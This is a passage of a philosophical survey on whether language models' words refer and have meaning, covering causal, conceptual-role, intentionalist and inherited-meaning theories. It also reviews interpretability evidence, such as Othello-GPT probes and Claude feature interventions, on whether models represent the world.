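Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. The words in a model's training text are connected to things by their history. People wrote "Peano" in that text because of a chain that begins with Peano, and the model writes the name because of the text. Neither the model nor Luke needs access to this history for the name to refer to Peano. This is compatible with part of Bender and Koller's argument, which was about whether a system can *learn* how words relate to things. Luke hasn't learned this either, since he can't tell Peano from Gödel, but his word still refers to Peano.

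Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that he could write about Peano. The example is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without having perceived anything. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we naturally assume that Izzy means something by his replies since he is human.

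On this view, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does. They consider whether a member must draw roughly the same inferences as other members, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what they learn best, but a requirement to have certain intentions would be harder to meet.

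### Whether keeping a reference takes an intention

Kripke realised that the chain of speakers who pass on a name can break. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, they got the name from other people but don't use it for the emperor. Kripke therefore required that anyone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a model has no intentions, it seems unable to meet this condition.

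Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must require very little. Small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or linguistic communities, so an implicit intention to go along with other people's use must be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model has even that implicit intention.

The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words can refer without them. In his view, Kripke's condition serves only to guarantee that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. People are free to use a name differently, so their intentions have to provide that guarantee. A model's design can provide it instead, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training text.

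Green objects that models don't use words exactly as people do. Someone in the training text may have called a beach ball red while looking at it, and a model without sight can't do that. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that this doesn't affect reference, since on Kripke's theory people can name things they couldn't recognise. Koch is right, but there is a better reason for doubt. If a user asks for a name for a pet aardvark and the model suggests "Napoleon", it departs from its training text exactly as Kripke's aardvark owner departs from earlier uses of the name. So a model's design ensures only by default that it continues the training text's use of a name, though that is still enough for an ordinary sentence such as "Peano was a mathematician".

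Green's own account relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to a language's grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and it still means that the dog barks. Since models are sensitive to grammar, their words also keep their usual meanings. The account also covers words such as "all" and "if", which nobody introduced by pointing at something. Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions too, because someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". But the person's knowledge of grammar plays no part in producing the cough, so Green's condition already excludes it.

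Jessica Pepp drops the intention requirement in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, she draws on cases of involuntary reference and on how children use language to argue that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Someone can apparently utter a colleague's name while asleep, for example, without intending anything. One can then say that the aardvark's owner breaks the chain by deciding to use the name in a new way, and that a speaker who makes no such decision leaves it intact. This seems the simplest account of both cases, and it lets a model's "Peano" refer to Peano.

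In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) denies that models are connected to these chains at all, but thinks their outputs can still be true or false because of what their designers intended.

### Meaning as a place in a web

Other philosophers and psychologists doubt that meaning depends on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing to point to. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. We would accept all of these as stamps, even without having considered them in advance, because people (or ants) would pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered.

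On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its connections with concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, it was obvious that people could use them to buy stamps. The place of a word or concept in this network of connections is its conceptual role.

Piantadosi and Hill think models can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts helped produce the text. Scientists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces them, and a model may similarly work back from sentences to the relations between concepts. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from its training data or task alone. Piantadosi and Hill accept that models lack some parts of a concept's role, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat reference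 as another part of that role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

This account works well for "mathematician", whose meaning has a lot to do with proofs, theorems and numbers, but less well for "Peano". For Luke, the role of "Peano" is "the person who proved arithmetic incomplete", so if conceptual role determined reference, his word would refer to Gödel. One could add "the person other people call Peano" to the role, but then the history of other people's use determines who that is.

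Millière and Buckner report the related objection that it is hard to work out from words' roles the conditions under which a sentence is true. Suppose that on a distant planet another man named Peano published the same axioms as ours did, but he secretly bought them from an assistant and knew no mathematics. People there connect "Peano" and "mathematician" with the same ideas as we do. Yet "Peano was a mathematician" is true in our language and false in theirs, because "Peano" refers to a different man in each.

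Even the word "and" causes trouble for the theory. Its role seems to be that anyone who accepts two sentences can join them with "and", and anyone who accepts the joined sentence can infer each part. An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high. But nothing in the circuit determines that a high voltage stands for "true". If an engineer decides that a low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "or". A model's web of relations is vastly richer than one gate and can be interpreted in far fewer ways, but it still can't determine whether "Peano" refers to our Peano or the one on the distant planet.

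Another objection is holism. If a word's meaning is its place in the whole web, changing any part of the web could change every meaning in it. Someone who learned that Peano also designed a simplified form of Latin would mean something new by "Peano". People with different beliefs about Peano could never quite disagree, because they would mean different things by his name. Piantadosi and Hill say that meaning can gradually become richer, as the concept of water did when people discovered that it was H₂O. They could answer that two people need only have similar webs. A model could then share much of our concept of a mathematician without sharing all of it. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a way to decide which connections matter most.

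It is also unclear whether a model's statistical relations are the right kind. "Mathematician" often occurs near "theorem", but that pattern doesn't commit anyone to a claim, whereas someone who says that Peano was a mathematician is committed to his having been a person. Ned Block's version of the theory, one of the best known, also requires the web of relations to connect perception with action. A model trained only on text has no obvious equivalent of perception or action.

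### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences don't mean anything:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore what they produce has no literal meaning.

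The case that reference requires intentions begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, so her intention must determine what "bat" means here. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, if the speaker intends a comparison with other five-year-olds.

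Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which language a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and it is enough that one of them caused her to speak.

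These examples show that a speaker's intentions can determine which of a word's available meanings applies, but not that words have no meaning without intentions. In another of Hattangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears that "a bat" is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant. Her word means whatever the first speaker intended. Hattangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare and that Sita must still defer to that speaker. But we use names this way all the time, as Luke does with "Peano".

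When several people share a name, it may seem to need a speaker's intention to pick out one of them. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main source of the information a system has associated with it. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that if the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Green answers more plausibly that the surrounding text often determines which person is meant. "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, and to the shipping magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. Sometimes nothing determines the referent, but people's words can also be ambiguous without their noticing.

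Hattangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have the required intentions:

- The software that divides text into tokens does so by frequency, so the pieces often don't match units of meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it has no way of knowing that its data are language.
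- Training only rewards predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model had would be about tokens.
- When someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita thinks of those places and the subway, while a model calculates which tokens are likely.

The point about "bat" is true only when the word enters the network. Attention then adjusts the word's list of numbers to fit the surrounding words, so "cricket bat" and "fruit bat" can lead to different internal states. The argument from training is an instance of Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. The contrast with Sita is too sharp, because Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal states for Texas that help cause its answer "Austin". These reasons don't establish that models lack communicative intentions, though models may still lack them, since having a state that carries information about Texas is not the same as wanting to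 tell someone about it.

Hattangadi and Schoubye must also explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. In their view, readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call "ersatz meaning". Suppose a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "A bat is a mammal and can fly." Nothing makes this "bat" refer to the animal, but readers assume it does because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. They may learn something as a result.

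This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the interpretation is so often true. Reading the ants' trail as English is just as easy, but it would be a bad way to learn about Peano. A model's output is a better source because it depends on what people who knew about Peano wrote. It is hard to see why this dependence can't also give the words their meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that tree rings are informative too but have no linguistic meaning. That is true, but we don't learn from tree rings by reading them as English. Readers get the information in "Peano was a mathematician" only if they give the words their ordinary meanings.

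### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have found out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a version of this view that they call bibliotechnism, which adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly argue that models get round the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

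On this view, a model's text can only have derivative meaning. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident. However, a model also writes sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these can inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs:

- A program that copies long passages exactly works like a photocopier, so the passages keep their meaning.
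- A program that copies single words at random preserves the meaning of each word. But if the words happen to form a sentence, the sentence means nothing, because their combination is an accident.
- A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

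Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model must preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand its sentences by following the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar is not enough in general, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Models seem to preserve intelligibility, since they nearly always produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So the words in a model's sentence "Peano was a mathematician" inherit their meanings from people's earlier uses, and the sentence as a whole is meaningful because how the model combines words depends on how people combine them intelligibly. Shannon's word-pair program doesn't meet this standard for whole sentences, because it chooses each word based only on the one before.

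Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that models respond only to statistics. But a photocopier would also print the same page in both communities, so their objection would make photocopies meaningless too, and they agree that photocopies keep their meaning. The copies would differ in meaning because the originals do, just as the meaning of "water" differs between Earth and Twin Earth.

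### A name for something new

Inheritance can't explain how a name refers if the model made it up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used this name for him, so there was no reference to inherit.

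In a second case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Suppose it draws a cat, calls the left ear "Zib", and adds that Zib is bent. "Zib" can't have inherited its reference, because the ear didn't exist until the model drew it.

If models have no intentions, the reference might come from someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions | How they might give the name its reference | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
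| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rank answers in post-training | Their rankings align the model's words with human goals | Models without post-training can probably do the task too |
| Developers | They intend the outputs to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures | Another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user | The user intends the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | A randomly generated prompt could have the same wording and get the same answer, with no user involved |
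| The reader | The reader takes the name to refer to someone and gains knowledge that way | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain, the frog would be speaking English |

They consider the reader's intentions the most promising option for a bibliotechnist. But their objection to relying on the user's intentions instead is weaker than it looks. On their own account, a randomly generated prompt means nothing, even if it looks like a sensible request. A bibliotechnist can therefore say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody when the prompt is random, but refers to someone when a real user has asked for a name.

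A bigger problem is why the name should refer to Robespierre. Most of the description also fits his ally Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to whoever fits the text, it may not single out either man. If it refers to Robespierre, something inside the model must determine that, because his name isn't in the text. But GPT-4 may never have settled on anyone, and may just have added facts compatible with the earlier ones. An experiment like the one that replaced Texas with California could help. If replacing the model's internal activity for Robespierre with activity for Saint-Just changed the later facts to fit Saint-Just, that would be evidence that the model had settled on Robespierre.

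The cat's ear doesn't raise this problem, since the model has drawn it and identified it in words. Bibliotechnists might suggest that the sentence "The left ear is called Zib" inherits its meaning like any other new sentence, and that this is enough to name the ear. But on the standard theory, naming something requires an intention, so a machine that prints "This ship is called Victoria" on scrap paper hasn't named a ship.

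Lederman and Mahowald's preferred solution is that models have intentions. They rely on Dennett's *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must make accurate predictions in many situations and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, because we have no separate way to tell when it wants to. But suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The easiest way to predict that the model will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French is to assume that it believes what the user wrote. Interpretationism doesn't require the model to be conscious. If it is correct, GPT-4 could have named Robespierre in the same way a person would.

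This solves the problem by abandoning the bibliotechnist claim that models have no beliefs or intentions. Two other options are less drastic. One is Pepp's suggestion, reported by Millière and Buckner, that a model might be capable of "basic reference", which means having a particular object in mind without full beliefs or intentions about it. The other is to deny that the new names refer but accept that the familiar words around them keep their meaning, a view Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with.

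One can plausibly deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone if GPT-4 never settled on a particular person. Denying that "Zib" refers is less plausible, because a user can reply "Make Zib longer" and get the right ear changed. But then the user is using the name too, and the user's intentions can give it a reference. Only new names that no user has asked for and nobody has read yet still need an explanation. Such names are probably rare, and our intuitions about them are probably unreliable. So novel names are only weak evidence that models have intentions.

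### What the text has and what the model has

The theories disagree about the text, and they also differ in how much they credit to the model:

| Theory | "Peano was a mathematician", written by a model | What this requires of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal history without an intention | True, and about Peano | Continuing people's use of the name; it need not know anything about Peano |
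| Causal history with Kripke's intention | True if the model meets the condition | At least an implicit intention to use the name as others do |
| Conceptual role | Meaningful to the extent that the model's concepts resemble ours | A partial grasp of the concepts |
| Speaker's intentions | Meaningless if the model has no such intentions, though readers can give it a meaning | Intending to communicate something |
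| Inherited meaning | True, in the way a photocopied sentence is | Combining words in a way that preserves intelligibility |

For ordinary sentences like this one, the causal and inherited-meaning theories have the better case. Without assuming anything controversial about the model's mind, they explain why we can learn about Peano from a model's true sentences but not from the ants' trail. The conceptual-role theory accounts more naturally for general words such as "mathematician", and we can accept it for those words while explaining names by their history.

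In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguished between meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions and meaning that comes from the language the speaker uses. Human speech has both kinds. In Pepp's view, a model's text has only the second, but that doesn't make its meaning an illusion. "Peano was a mathematician" can therefore be a true sentence about Peano even if the model that wrote it has no idea who he was. To find out whether it does have some idea, we have to look inside the model.

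## Whether models represent the things their text is about

A language model computes long lists of numbers that change from token to token. Engineers tend to call one of these lists a representation if it helps turn the input into the output. Philosophers and cognitive scientists require more, because they use the word to explain how an animal, or a person with a map, deals with things that aren't in front of them. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, its owner uses that information to get around, and the map is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none. In this stricter sense, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong.

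The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed similar conditions for language models in 2023. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman keeps the conditions on information and use but drops the one on error, because accuracy alone doesn't explain success. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. But this second example involves a map that is wrong, so it already assumes that error is possible. Belief would require more than these conditions, such as the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

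Dretske's notion of information is too strict here because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a state that carries the information that there is a cat can occur only when there is a cat, so it could never be wrong. The usual substitute is mutual information, the measure in the data processing inequality. The condition requires only that mutual information be greater than zero, so it is easy to satisfy. The map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map to find out about the ink, so it doesn't represent the ink.

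### Testing for singular and plural

"The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model could get this right by tracking whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner use this case to explain how researchers test the conditions.

Researchers test for information with a probe. They run the model on many sentences, record its activity at one layer, train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using that activity, and test it on new sentences. If half the subjects are plural, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a subject's number before using the probe. A probe that is right 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, reduces that uncertainty to about 0.29 bits, so the activity carries at least 0.71 bits of information about the subject's number.

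The model might not use any of the information a probe finds in its activity. A large enough probe can also work out things the model hasn't. For example, if the activity recorded only a sentence's words and their order, the probe might learn to find the subject on its own.

To test for use, researchers intervene. In the simplest case, the probe looks along a single direction n of length 1 in the space of possible activity. It calculates n · h for the activity h and reads a positive result as plural and a negative one as singular. Researchers can then erase the information or reverse it:

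erased: h − (n · h)n  reversed: h − 2(n · h)n

If a probe's direction for grammatical number is n = (1, 0) and the model's internal state is h = (2, 5), the probe classifies the state as "plural". Erasing the component along n gives (0, 5), and reversing it gives (−2, 5). Both changes preserve the 5, which might carry other information. If the model now writes "is" instead of "are" and otherwise continues as before, it was using the information about number. Karim Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased number information in a similar way, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

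Interventions also help explain mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Either its internal state wrongly represented the subject as plural, or the state was right and a later step went wrong. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activity to "singular" makes the model write "is", the state was probably wrong and caused the mistake.

However, this reasoning assumes that the state is supposed to be about the subject. It could instead stand for "plural subject, or a plural noun nearby", in which case it was right about "the key to the cabinets". Philosophers discuss the same problem using frogs. A cell in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell stands for whatever makes it respond, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Both interpretations of the model's state fit the same measurements, so choosing between them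 requires an account of what the state is for rather than more probes and interventions.

### Where a function could come from

The leading account of representation comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Learning can similarly give functions to an individual's internal states by keeping the ones that help. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training does this in language models, though they don't claim that these models understand anything.

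They think it is fairly easy to show that a model's states carry information about the world, since people in contact with the world wrote the training text. It is harder to show that the states have the *function* of carrying this information. Pretraining rewards only predicting tokens, which seems to give the states functions that concern only tokens.

Their main answer is post-training. If the people who rank a model's answers prefer those with fewer falsehoods, post-training strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states help because they carry information about the world. By the same reasoning as for the heart, tracking the world becomes their function. A state that represents Sydney as Australia's capital is then wrong about Australia. The states can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function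 of pumping.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that pretraining is what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is a separate matter, since very simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

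This reply is fair, but the argument also depends on post-training having kept certain states *because* they carried information about the world. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether it survived training for that reason. They tested an agent in a toy grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that a mechanism contributed but could not establish why it had survived. Interventions on a finished language model likewise can't establish why training kept a state.

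It is also unclear what post-training selects for. The people judging answers can favor only those they believe are true, so if they share a misconception, training will strengthen states that track it. Perhaps the function of these states is to track what the judges believe rather than what is true. On ordinary subjects the judges' beliefs are nearly always true, so selection can't separate the two, just as the frog's evolution may not have separated flies from small dark moving things. This is less of a worry when a computer checks the answers, for instance by running a program the model has written.

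Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. So a network needs less capacity to work out the situation and predict the words from it than to memorize the descriptions, and training should favour the method that needs less. They expect this only in limited domains.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Both models would give the same answers and pass the same probes and interventions, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, only the trained one would represent anything. They accept this surprising consequence, and add that even a little training would begin to give the random model functions. Yetman's conditions don't mention history, so apparently either both models meet them or neither does.

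They also conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the things its text is about. They think CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with captions, is a poor candidate because its training rewards only correct matches. This is hard to reconcile with their argument from pretraining, since keeping track of dogs helps a network match photographs of dogs with captions, much as keeping track of situations helps a model predict words.

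### A game board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence that predicting text can produce such states comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares played, such as "E6, F4", without the rules or the colours of the discs, though the colours determine which moves are legal.

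Othello-GPT's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. To find out whether it had memorized sequences, the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on the full range of games. Its top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network does not look up its answers in a table.

A probe read the state of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, and let the network continue. Over 1,000 test positions, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, down from 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which therefore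 can't have appeared in any transcript.

These probes were small neural networks, because linear probes, which measure activity along a fixed direction, were wrong more than 20% of the time. So the probes might have been working out the board themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that Othello-GPT tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Suppose the direction d stands for "mine". A black disc then shifts the activity by +d when it is Black's turn and by −d when it is White's, so the shifts cancel out across turns and a linear probe for "black" does poorly. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked very well. Moving the activity along these directions flipped discs in the model's internal board, and its predicted moves changed to match.

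Othello-GPT has a world model by Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, which requires an internal structure that mirrors the relations among things in some domain and that the system's success depends on. They also describe two ways to make the definition stricter.

One possible requirement is that the model be coherent as a whole. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. One rule is, roughly, that if nobody has played B4 when someone plays A4, then B4 is empty. This is good evidence against a single general procedure for updating the board, but not against a representation of the board, because the rules concern how the network works out the colours, while the interventions test how it uses them.

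The other requirement is that the system use its model to plan by trying out possible futures. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. Its training also did little to encourage planning, since the task was to predict legal moves, not to win.

### Programs, places and dates

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard looked for something similar in a model they trained on made-up programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text gave a few examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never at the steps in between. As training went on, a probe became better at reading those intermediate states from the model's activity, and the model became better at writing programs, eventually getting 92.4% right.

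To check whether the probe was doing the interpreting, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, such as making "turn left" mean turning right. They recalculated the robot's path through the same programs and trained new probes to read the new path from the model's original activity. A probe that interpreted programs by itself should have learned either set of meanings equally well, but the new probes did considerably worse. The model's activity therefore carried information about what the commands really meant. This partly answers Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on Java code, though Jin and Rinard's model was given examples of results and Bender and Koller's was not.

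In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that models trained on ordinary text encode the approximate locations of places. They gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. With the largest model, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the positions of places they had not been trained on. Other probes recovered approximate dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

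A probe can predict where places are fairly well even if the model has no detailed map of the world. If the model's activations indicate only that a town is in France, a probe that puts the town in the middle of France is already nearly right. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of a probe's training, it placed towns in those countries less accurately, though still better than chance. These results are mainly evidence that the model contains information about location, and they don't show that it uses a map to answer questions, such as which of two towns is further north.

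There is better evidence that models learn the structure of a domain from text, as well as isolated facts. Patel and Pavlick also showed GPT-3 sixty colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. According to Yetman, the right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they scrambled the pairs at random, it was 13%.

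Some sceptics reply that models use approximate look-up. In Yetman's illustration, a translation program groups words by the letter pairs they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but it groups the word with "kitten" and so gives the right French translation. Yetman answers that these groupings are representations too. They are, but they represent spelling rather than cats, so this answer leaves open what a model's representations are about.

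### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict well and still represent poorly what produces its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through New York. The models nearly always gave legal directions, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those directions, it contained streets that couldn't exist. Some of the models failed often when forced to take occasional detours, though a model trained on random routes did much better.

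In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to astronomy. They trained a model on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If the model had organised what it knew around Newton's law, it should have generalized from a few examples to forces that fit

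F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The formula that best described the model's predictions was nonsense, with one sine function inside another, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. The history of astronomy shows this too, since Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. The model may well have represented positions and speeds but not forces, which it didn't need for its predictions. So a model that predicts text about a subject well has probably picked up whatever the predictions depend on, but that may not include what a scientist would consider most important.

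Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the correct board. Li's probes show that the model contained information about every square, but it gave more weight to whatever affected the next move.

### Results from larger models

The studies of games, grids and orbits used small networks that the researchers trained themselves. Since 2025, the best evidence about commercial models has come from experiments like the one that replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. An internal state meets the conditions on information and use if it carries information about Texas and replacing it changes the answer in the right way.

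In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question. The three languages use different words for these ideas, so the features don't stand for a particular word.

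They also found a simple kind of planning, which Othello-GPT showed no sign of. When they asked the model to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". The model represented a word in advance, so this is evidence of planning but not of a representation of rabbits.

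Models represent some things that belong only to text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), another study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, looked at text with lines of a fixed width. The model tracked how many characters it had used on the current line and how much room was left, which it needed to predict when to start a new line.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), also from Anthropic, examined activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to words for emotions. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose towards a dangerous level, the activity for "afraid" increased and the activity for "calm" decreased. Only the number in the prompt had changed, which suggests that the model tracks how dangerous the situation is and not just how alarming the words are. The test doesn't show whether the model feels fear. It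 also doesn't rule out that the model is predicting alarmed language because text about large doses tends to contain it.

### Swapped roles in brains and models

Another approach is to compare a model's internal states with human brain activity. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) had 30 people read 108 sentences four times each in a brain scanner. The sentences came in six groups of 18, and sentences in the same group shared many words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which have the same words but describe different events.

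For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how alike the two patterns of brain activity were, and how alike a model's two lists of numbers were. They then checked whether the pairs that were more alike in the model were also more alike in the brain. A correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement on the order, 0 no relation, and a negative number a tendency to disagree. They tested eight language models of the modern type, called transformers, among them an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and several other methods. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. For the 918 pairs within groups, the main results were:

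| How the method represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of its words, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Words sorted by role (who did what to whom) | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| Diagram of how its parts relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |

Averaging word vectors gives "The director brought the cameraman" and "The cameraman brought the director" the same numbers. The transformers did better, but they still represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The journal eLife assessed an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), and called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

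The result counts against using these models as theories of how the brain represents sentences. As Fodor and colleagues note, it doesn't show that models fail to represent who did what. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences' similarity directly, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, better than any other method. The method that sorts words by role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. A language model therefore had the information, even though that information had little influence on the lists of numbers the researchers compared. For several of the models, each list was an average over all the tokens in the sentence, which may hide much of the structure.

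Interventions give more direct evidence. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that placed different people in different cities. They found that the models add a kind of tag to their internal activity for each person and a matching tag to their activity for that person's city. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models swapped their answers about who lived where.

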